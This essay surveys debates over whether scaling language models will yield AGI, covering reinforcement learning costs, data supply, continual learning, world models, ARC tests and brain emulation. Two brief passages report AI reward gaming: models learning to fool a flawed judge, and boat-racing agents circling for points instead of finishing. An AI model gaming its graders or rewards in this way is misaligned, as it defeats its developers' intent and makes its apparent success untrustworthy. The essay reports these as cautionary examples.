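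Tools help for a similar reason. An agent that runs its own code receives the error message and can try again, so it doesn't have to get everything right the first time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Gary Marcus credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and other conventional software around the models. He considers this a success for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His argument is a fair objection to the claim that a bigger network is enough, but a weaker one to scaling as companies now practise it, because the trained model still has to write the code, choose when to run it and interpret the result.

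### Work that is hard to check

Most of these methods involve checking the model's work. Checks supply the reward in reinforcement learning, select the best of many attempts, and show an agent when its code has failed. Unsurprisingly, mathematics and programming have gained the most, since work in these fields is easier to check.

A program can score ten thousand attempts at fixing a bug overnight by running the tests. A decision to close a branch office is harder to score, because the office closes only once, the results take years to show, and the managers may still disagree about whether it was a mistake. Timothy B. Lee makes the same point about benchmarks in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Benchmarks mostly use self-contained tasks with clear goals, while tasks in a real workplace depend on other tasks and other people, and the goal can change halfway through.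 Ord adds in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026) that benchmark scores have become less representative of other skills since companies began training heavily on checkable ones.

How much this matters for AGI depends on how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. Sceptics have long thought that they carry over badly. In 2023, Patel's sceptic pointed to a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. As late as autumn 2025, critics could still ask why models that had read nearly everything had produced no new result in any science. Models met that challenge in 2026 with results in mathematics, but answers in mathematics can be checked, so those results are little evidence of how models will do at less checkable work, such as that of a branch office.

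There are reasons to expect some transfer. Models that train on code get better at reasoning in ordinary language, and habits such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in almost any job. A second model can also grade work that no program can. As Patel's believer argued, it only has to judge answers better than the first model writes them. But training against a flawed judge also rewards answers that merely fool it, and the flaws matter more the longer a developer trains against them.

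Mertens and colleagues' study of workplace tasks found steady gains across many kinds of text-based work, which suggests that progress has not been confined to code and mathematics. The study doesn't show whether those gains came from reinforcement learning that transferred from those fields or from better pretraining, which would help with all kinds of tasks even without transfer. If transfer is weak, each occupation whose work is hard to check would need its own graders and training, and AGI would come much later than the mathematics results suggest.

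### Will the data run out?

Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. These figures are rough because the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies between collections of text, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often train a model of a given size on far more text than these estimates recommend, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

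The supply of text is harder to estimate. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), which discloses that an AI wrote it, puts good public text at 10 to 50 trillion tokens and cites a projection that it will run out between 2026 and 2028. The smaller of those two models needs about 21 trillion tokens, so the estimated supply may or may not be enough for it and is far too small for the larger one.

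Patel's sceptic thought the shortfall was far worse. The sceptic extrapolated that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 calculations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. Developers can reuse text several times and add images and video, but the sceptic called these one-off gains that could never keep up with exponential growth in compute.

The best reply is that reinforcement learning makes its own data. Each attempt at a problem is new text, and grading shows which attempts are worth learning from. The constraint is then the supply of good problems with reliable graders, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce elsewhere. The sceptic's extrapolation also looks worse now, because AI does research-level mathematics even though no company has come near 10^35 calculations. Even pretraining has sped up during 2026, the first year in which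 the text was supposed to run out. The data limit does apply to pretraining ever-larger models on public text alone, but companies no longer rely on that strategy.

### Are the models too unreliable?

Marcus's main complaint is that the models are unreliable. By spring 2026 the best model could complete software tasks that take a human up to 16 hours, but that figure requires success only half the time. At 80% success, METR's figure for the same model was about three hours, and Marcus notes that there is no data for 95% or 99%.

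Reliability is rising faster than most forecasters expected, but models can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete dependably. When a program can check the work, repeated attempts make up much of the difference. A model that fails half the time is still very useful if it costs little to run and its failures are obvious. When the work is hard to check, either mistakes get through or a person has to review everything, which removes much of the saving. The objection that models are unreliable is therefore strongest for jobs where reinforcement learning is hardest to apply.

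### What would more reinforcement learning cost?

Ord's October 2025 essay gives the most detailed argument that the current approach will become too expensive. Ord compares OpenAI's o1 chart, in which 100 times as much test-time compute raised the competition score from 20% to 80%, with a second chart, in which 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 roughly agrees, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

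Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Other researchers had estimated that such a step is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, it would need about 1,000,000 times more compute to match one step. Ord thinks it is so inefficient because the model may learn only whether a long chain of reasoning was right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

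The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because companies had been doing almost none of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much adds only 10%. But once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which xAI appeared to do for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A further millionfold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

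The argument rests on a few charts from one company, with the compute axis unlabelled, and it assumes that the methods of 2025 won't change. A better training method would get more from the same compute. Successful long reasoning can also become training data for the next model, so some of the compute used to run today's models can produce lasting improvements. The essay also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which stopped being true a few months later.

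None of this refutes Ord. In the 2026 discussion thread, he said reinforcement learning had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases, and he expected noticeable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026.

### What researchers thought in 2025

Many AI researchers have doubted that scaling is enough. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. More than 60% thought that human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

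The survey was done before AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved any famous open problem, so it is a poor guide to what the same people think now. Whether the majority was wrong depends partly on what they meant by "current approaches". Anyone who meant pretraining alone has a good case, because the progress of 2024 and 2025 also needed reinforcement learning. If they included reasoning models, which were then a few months old, they probably expected less from them than the models have delivered. But the survey asked about AGI, and mathematical results can't settle whether current approaches will reach it.

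Some people who run AI companies also expect a new idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI has bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that would improve on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. He also suggested using AI to help look for it. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* overstates Altman's concession, since a better design could exist even if the present one is good enough to reach AGI.

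### Has scaling hit a wall?

People have announced the end of scaling about once a year. In 2023 Patel's sceptic saw signs of a plateau because Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 despite using an estimated five times the compute. In late 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. After GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, Chaubard wrote in *Shots on Goal* that it was "safe to say that this path is dead", referring to next-token prediction plus longer reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the age of scaling had given way to a new age of research. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), a Stanford report in November 2026 also found that scaling was reaching its limits.

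The losses OpenAI published later that month show that the earlier announcements were partly right. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining still works.

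The change of pace may be less sharp than it looks. The figures cover 13 models, all from OpenAI, tested on a small sample of the company's own code. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could have hidden some of the earlier progress. Mowshowitz thinks this could explain the curve but doubts that it does.

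The case against a wall still holds without that curve. AI came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath during 2026, and the open problems it has solved were not on any benchmark. People who declared a wall had often noticed a real slowdown in one ingredient and assumed the others could not make up for it. Reinforcement learning made up for it in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining picked up again in 2026.

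This only partly supports the claim that no new idea is needed. OpenAI attributes the faster pretraining mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI itself. Turning language models into reasoning models also took research. The claim is more plausible if "scaling" includes steady improvements to the same basic method. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that this method will stop working soon, although several prominent researchers have left large companies to try a different one.

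The next year should be informative because the two sides expect different things. Ord expects scaling to matter noticeably less from 2027. OpenAI thinks pretraining research could produce a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics as early as 2027, and expects further surprising abilities once its loss reaches about 0.70.

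## Does AGI need a different way of learning?

Some well-known AI researchers think scaling will never turn a language model into AGI, and two of them have each raised more than a billion dollars to try something else. If they are right, AGI could be far off, or it could arrive suddenly once someone finds a missing idea, using far less compute than companies use today. Which is more plausible depends on what current models lack and how hard it would be to add.

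### Why notes may not amount to learning

Critics most often fault language models for lacking continual learning, the ability to learn lasting new skills while in use, without a new training run. After training a model, the developer freezes its weights, the internal numbers that hold what it has learned. Users can still give the model new information through its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but this doesn't change the weights, so the model starts the next conversation without that information. The usual remedy is for the program around the model to save notes and include them in the context window next time.

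In June 2025 Patel argued that this gap, rather than a lack of raw intelligence, was the main obstacle to AGI. Patel had used models to help produce a podcast and found them passable at many tasks but unable to improve with feedback as an employee would. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) recounts Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. If each child instead got only one attempt, and the next child got only written notes on what had gone wrong, none would ever learn to play. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel expected AI to learn on the job as people do by 2032.

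Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, makes a more technical version of the argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He considers a language model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it could not solve tricky new problems in the subject, however long it reasoned. His reason is that the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and harder ideas have to build on easier ones from layer to layer. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrices first. A model that learned about matrices in training can start from there, but this one would have to work them out again for every token. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. A human student might need months with the same books,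 but each idea would change the student's brain and make the next one easier to learn.

In the comments on the post, a reader named Alex replies that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. It can write an explanation, read it back and build on it, and reinforcement learning could make it better at writing explanations it can use. Byrnes answers that such an explanation is just one more textbook. Alex also doubts that AI would need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, since its training already covers so much.

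Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment, so we don't know who is right about entirely new fields. Most learning at work is less demanding. An assistant who learns that a client hates phone calls can write that down, and a model can use the note as well as a person. Notes help least with skills that people can't put into words, like playing the saxophone or sensing when an interview has become dull.

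### Longer memory, retraining and the evidence from 2026

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that ordinary improvements to notes and long context would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Models were getting better at finding details in long texts and at judging when a note matters. In one test with an irrelevant note about an apple, Claude ignored the note, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it.

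Companies can also retrain often, for example by collecting successful sessions from a coding agent each month and using them to train the next version. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but denies that it is continual learning. The next version would have more general knowledge of programming, but it might still lack information about why a particular company's code is so disorganized.

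Catastrophic forgetting is an obstacle to the obvious solution of updating the weights after every job. Training on a new task changes the weights to reduce errors on that task, without protecting what they stored before. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes this as one side of a trade-off, known to researchers since the 1980s, between being able to learn new things and retaining old ones.

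Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that tries to avoid this, published in October 2026 by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research. The model holds new information in temporary memory while in use. In a scheduled "sleep" phase, it stops taking input, opens up unused parameters and moves the new information into them, so that the new information doesn't overwrite older knowledge. It then generates practice examples that mix different subjects, and trains on the best ones. When the researchers taught the model a series of unfamiliar languages, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary retraining caused forgetting.

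Other researchers have had models edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports two such experiments from November. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the other, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own and raised its score on problems it had not seen from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Continual learning is meant to accumulate gains, but every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not carry over.

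Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. These results fall short of that, because they come from controlled tests and none involves a model that gets steadily better at one job over months. But they are a reason to doubt that frozen weights are a permanent limit. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that if such techniques scale and no other major obstacle appears, AGI could come sooner than people expect.

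In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel drew the opposite conclusion from how AI companies behave. They were training models in individual office skills, such as making PowerPoint slides, which would be unnecessary if they expected models to pick up such skills on the job. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in two years would still want to sell models that can make slides in the meantime.

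### How much data do people and models need?

Even a model that never stopped learning would be of limited use if it learned too slowly. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they apply less of what they have learned to new situations.

Models need more examples than people do. Someone who reads or hears 30,000 words a day encounters about 220 million words in twenty years. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, more than 4,000 times as many. The difference is even larger for driving. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation.

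These comparisons make people look like better learners than they are. A sixteen-year-old starts driving lessons with sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, and a brain that evolved for both. Waymo's total includes passenger trips made after the system could already drive, so it doesn't measure how much practice the system needed to learn. A language model also learns medicine, law and dozens of languages from its trillion words, a range no person covers. The developer pays for that training once and can then run any number of copies. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggests that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world.

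Byrnes thinks the number of examples isn't the main issue, because people often do things that nobody has done before, for which there are no examples. Someone who opens a restaurant learns by running it. To get a language model to do the same, a developer might collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated one. Needing a lot of data only adds expense if the data is cheap to get, but it becomes a barrier when the data doesn't exist, as with a new kind of business or a new science.

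### Predicting in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is what models learn to predict. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which are learned internal simulations that predict what will happen next, including the effects of actions. Google's Genie 3 makes these predictions by generating every pixel of a scene. Such a system uses much of its computation on unpredictable, unimportant details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

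LeCun's alternative is called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network takes the summary of one part and predicts the summary of another, such as the next few seconds. Training compares the predicted summary with the actual one instead of comparing pictures, so the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves. The encoder could also end up giving every video the same summary, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so the training method has to prevent that.

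A robot can use such a model to plan. It predicts the result of many possible arm movements, picks the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the goal, makes the movement and looks again. With Meta's V-JEPA 2, a robot could follow commands to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun wants to extend this to abstract goals such as "launch in a new market", which the system would break down into steps and then smaller steps. So far, this kind of planning has worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

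World models are an alternative to scaling, but they also need a lot of data. The most useful data is first-person video of ordinary chores, which is so scarce that companies pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry. The head of Odyssey, another company in the field, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

It isn't clear that language models lack world models. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board inside it. Predicting text can therefore produce a world model, but accurate predictions don't guarantee a good one. Another group trained models to give nearly flawless driving directions for New York, then found that the models' internal map contained impossible routes.

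### Learning from experience instead of from people

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on it, object to how much language models learn by imitating people. They want an agent to act, see what happens and learn from that. Sutton and Andrew Barto described one way to do so in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation, and corrects the estimate after every step:

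V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the one that followed, and r is the reward it received in between. γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets the size of each correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 50% after the next pair of moves. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, which means later rewards aren't discounted, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 59%. Over many games, wins and losses at the end gradually change its estimates for positions much earlier in the game.

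Silver's AlphaZero learned in a related way, by playing against itself, and in 2017 it beat the leading chess program without studying any human games. In April 2026 Silver raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence this way, without imitating any human data. Language models use reinforcement learning to build on what they learned in pretraining, whereas Silver wants it to produce the intelligence from the start.

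Games are as easy to score as code, and a computer can play millions of them. Work in a real hospital is harder to score and can't be repeated millions of times. A badly chosen score can also teach an agent the wrong thing. When OpenAI trained agents on a boat-racing game, the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A good world model would help by letting an agent practice in simulation first, but someone would still have to decide what to reward. Ineffable has no product yet, so the main evidence for its approach still comes from games.

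### Program search and the ARC tests

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills efficiently and that models should learn them by searching for programs. Given a few examples of a puzzle, the system looks for a short program, such as "flip the grid, then turn blue squares red", that turns every input into the right output. It then runs that program on the next input. The number of candidates grows very fast as programs get longer. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion five-step programs, so Chollet proposes having a neural network suggest which ones to try first.

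ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can learn, with no more experience than people need. The first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, are puzzles with coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize (2025) reports that at the end of 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers scored 54%. The scores below, from AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI* (2026), are from November 2026.

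| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 77.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95% | 99.9% |

Language models, supposedly the wrong kind of system, have now nearly finished all three tests. But Astra played ARC-AGI-3 in a way that Chollet might recognise. It wrote down each game's rules and objects in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves. When it had a code interpreter, it wrote small programs to simulate the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. Tycho had a model write a program that simulated a game and test it against what had happened. So program search may well be useful for AGI, but a language model can apparently do it without a new architecture.

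Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on 96% of levels Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. However, the comparison leaves out what Astra and the human players had learned before the game began.

In the tests, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. Patel was right that notes lose something important, but Astra recovered it without any change to its weights. Human players took only about ten minutes per game, though, so the results are weak evidence about learning a job over months. ARC Prize does not consider Astra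 to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world often lacks.

### A brain-like algorithm on a gaming computer

In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes makes the most surprising claim about an idea AI still lacks, that human intelligence comes mostly from a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex has a similar structure throughout, and the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is quite small. Yet with that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes expects researchers to discover the algorithm eventually, without having to copy any particular person's brain.

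Byrnes guesses that AI using this algorithm could train from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022. Once it did anything impressive that language models can't, it would need 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, or much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. That research would take at most two years, and possibly no time at all.

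The jump would be sudden because a brain-like system, unlike a language model, wouldn't get useful abilities early by imitating people. It would have to work everything out for itself and would look useless until most of the research was done, so companies would have little warning.

A commenter named Ryan doubts this because he thinks researchers would probably build a weaker version first, combine it with language models to make it useful, and run it in enormous data centres long before anyone could run it on a gaming chip. Another objection is that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so a partial copy of the algorithm should be useful too. The reply is that copying is different from inventing, since someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

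Byrnes shows that a better algorithm exists, since brains run one, but the claim that it is simple and cheap is much less secure. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for a long time without agreeing on how it works. But researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on the scale of a brain. In the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, one commenter estimates that a human lifetime's worth of brain computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the commenter would not put the chance of AGI within ten years above 25% on these grounds alone.

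### How long would a new method take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that AGI could come soon even if the critics are right that language models will never become AGI. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, so an equally important invention has even odds of arriving within another nine. In a simple version of the rule, after T years without a successor, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T/(T + t). With T at 9, there is a 25% chance of a successor within three years.

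| Size of the missing idea | Age of the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| As big as deep learning | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander uses the earlier dates to show that needing a new idea is no reason to relax. But the same rule gives a one-in-four chance of still waiting in 2053 or even 2074, so it supports a wide range of dates more than an early one.

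Alexander also argues that companies could use a new idea quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres for that now exist. If language models stopped improving, companies would try the alternatives they already had. New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but the number of researchers has also grown very quickly.

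Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the theory of AI alignment, is more sceptical that extra researchers help. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI probably needs several deep insights into intelligence that have to come in order, and that most new researchers are scaling and adjusting existing ideas. Benson-Tilsen also warns against thinking that AGI "just needs" one ingredient, such as memory or continual learning, because the first working version of an idea is usually much weaker than the version people had in mind. Google's sleep method might be an example, since remembering new languages falls far short of mastering a new profession.

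When AGI arrives depends heavily on how many insights are missing. Suppose they come one after another, each taking nine years on average and equally likely to come at any time. The chance of having them all within ten years is then about 67% if one is missing, 31% if two are, and 10% if three are. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Benson-Tilsen didn't say how many are missing, but in 2023 gave AGI only a 3–10% chance over the following 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075. AGI here means AI that can affect the world as much as humanity does, by working out how to do new things.

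That forecast predates reasoning models, and AI's recent proofs in mathematics are a reason to move it earlier. Byrnes once used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how an idea can elude everyone for a very long time, even with a million-dollar prize on offer. Inc. Russia reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved it in November 2026. AI might therefore also help find the missing ideas about intelligence, although Byrnes expects language models to be no more than useful research tools. The comparison is limited because the hypothesis was a precise question, and nobody has yet stated precisely what today's models are missing.

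## Could AGI come from copying the brain, or from many systems working together?

Two routes to AGI might avoid the need to discover what today's models are missing. Engineers could copy a human brain, which some people consider the surest route because the brain is the only general intelligence known to exist. Or they could connect many limited AI systems whose combined abilities cover what people can do, in which case AGI may never be a single system.

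### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a software model of it that behaves in essentially the same way. The original roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes behind the behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

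To copy a brain, technicians first preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the points where it passes signals to other neurons. People correct the software's mistakes, and the result is a wiring map called a connectome. Next, researchers give every neuron and synapse a rule for how it responds to incoming signals, based on recordings from living brains where available. Finally, a computer applies those rules repeatedly while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

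In principle, people could copy a brain without understanding intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete description of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, would be enough. Byrnes instead expects a route that depends on understanding the cortex's learning algorithm.

### How far the wiring maps have got

The largest map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone* and reported 125 million connections. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The storage figures below are estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues for images at 10-nanometre resolution.

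| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Storage for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, 1986 | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Brain and nerve cord, 2026 | About 80 terabytes (brain only) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

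A human brain has over 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly map. At the fly project's rate of labour, mapping a mouse brain would take about 18,000 person-years, and a human brain about 23 million. Those figures are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Imaging is also slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would require 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain.

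The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100, a 165-fold fall over about four decades. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. Bringing that down to $1 billion would require a further 8,600-fold fall, to about one cent per neuron.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. A simplified model of a mouse brain would need 1–2 terabytes of memory, which a few current AI chips could supply. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used very simple neurons and were not based on a real map of human brain wiring.

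### Why a wiring map doesn't determine behaviour

A wiring map records which neurons connect and at how many points. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of what it leaves out, such as the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts, and ten synapses send it a signal at once. With the same wiring, the neuron fires if each synapse adds a whole millivolt but not if each adds half a millivolt.

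Researchers have had the worm's wiring map for 40 years but still can't reproduce its full range of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 of its neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a constant, the only number they tuned. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. So wiring alone can explain a lot in a fly, though it may explain less in a person because, as Mineault points out, learning shapes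 much more of what the mammalian cortex does.

The startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body and presented it in March 2026 as the first full emulation of its kind. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that deep learning could train a neural network based on a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain, and Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

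Recording living brains would supply much of the missing information, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons out of 70 million, and light scatters too much in brain tissue to reach the deeper ones. Researchers will therefore need a way to predict how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They may be able to learn how to do this by studying small animals. Januszewski and Jain's team has released preliminary data on both the wiring and the activity of a single larval zebrafish.

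### Hanson's case for emulation, and what happened to it

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that emulation could come before other kinds of AGI, most fully in the 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Emulation needs better scanners, better models of brain cells and cheaper computers, and Hanson thought all three could be ready within about a century.

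The argument assumed that AI would keep improving slowly, but it has improved faster than that. Most forecasters now expect AI to reach human level before brain emulation does. Even the cautious forecasts for AGI on LEAP's definition have medians around 2050, while Januszewski and Jain describe modelling the human brain's neurons as "out of reach". For emulation to come first, AI would probably have to stall for decades while neuroscience sped up. More money could speed up neuroscience a good deal, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

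AI tools are already speeding up work on brain emulation. Tracing a fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work in a 2018 project, and 19 minutes in a later one that relied more on AI. AI might also learn to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure, which is the part nobody knows how to do. But brains would still need slicing and imaging. And an AI that could solve the remaining scientific problems without much human help might already qualify as AGI, in which case emulation would result from AGI rather than lead to it.

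Brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, so in one sense it is fair to call emulation the surest route. But nobody knows how much detail a copy needs. Copying neurons and synapses may be enough, in which case the main problems are scale and measurement. The estimates above are far too low if the copy also has to track individual molecules.

### General ability from many limited systems

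A company can design an airliner even though none of its employees could design one alone, and AI systems might similarly become generally capable by working together. Eric Drexler called this possibility Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each service is a system that does a particular kind of task, such as translating contracts or checking a design for faults.

In his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can be general, although each service may be narrow, because the collection can keep adding services. He describes AI research and development as a collection of tasks. As AI automates those tasks, new services become easier to develop, until they cover practically everything people want done. If someone needs a service that doesn't exist, the existing services develop it.

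This would also get around the lack of continual learning. A network could gain a lasting skill by adding a new specialist, even if none of its models learned on the job. But language models have turned out to be much broader than the specialised services in Drexler's proposal. One model can translate the contract, check the design and write the code for both.

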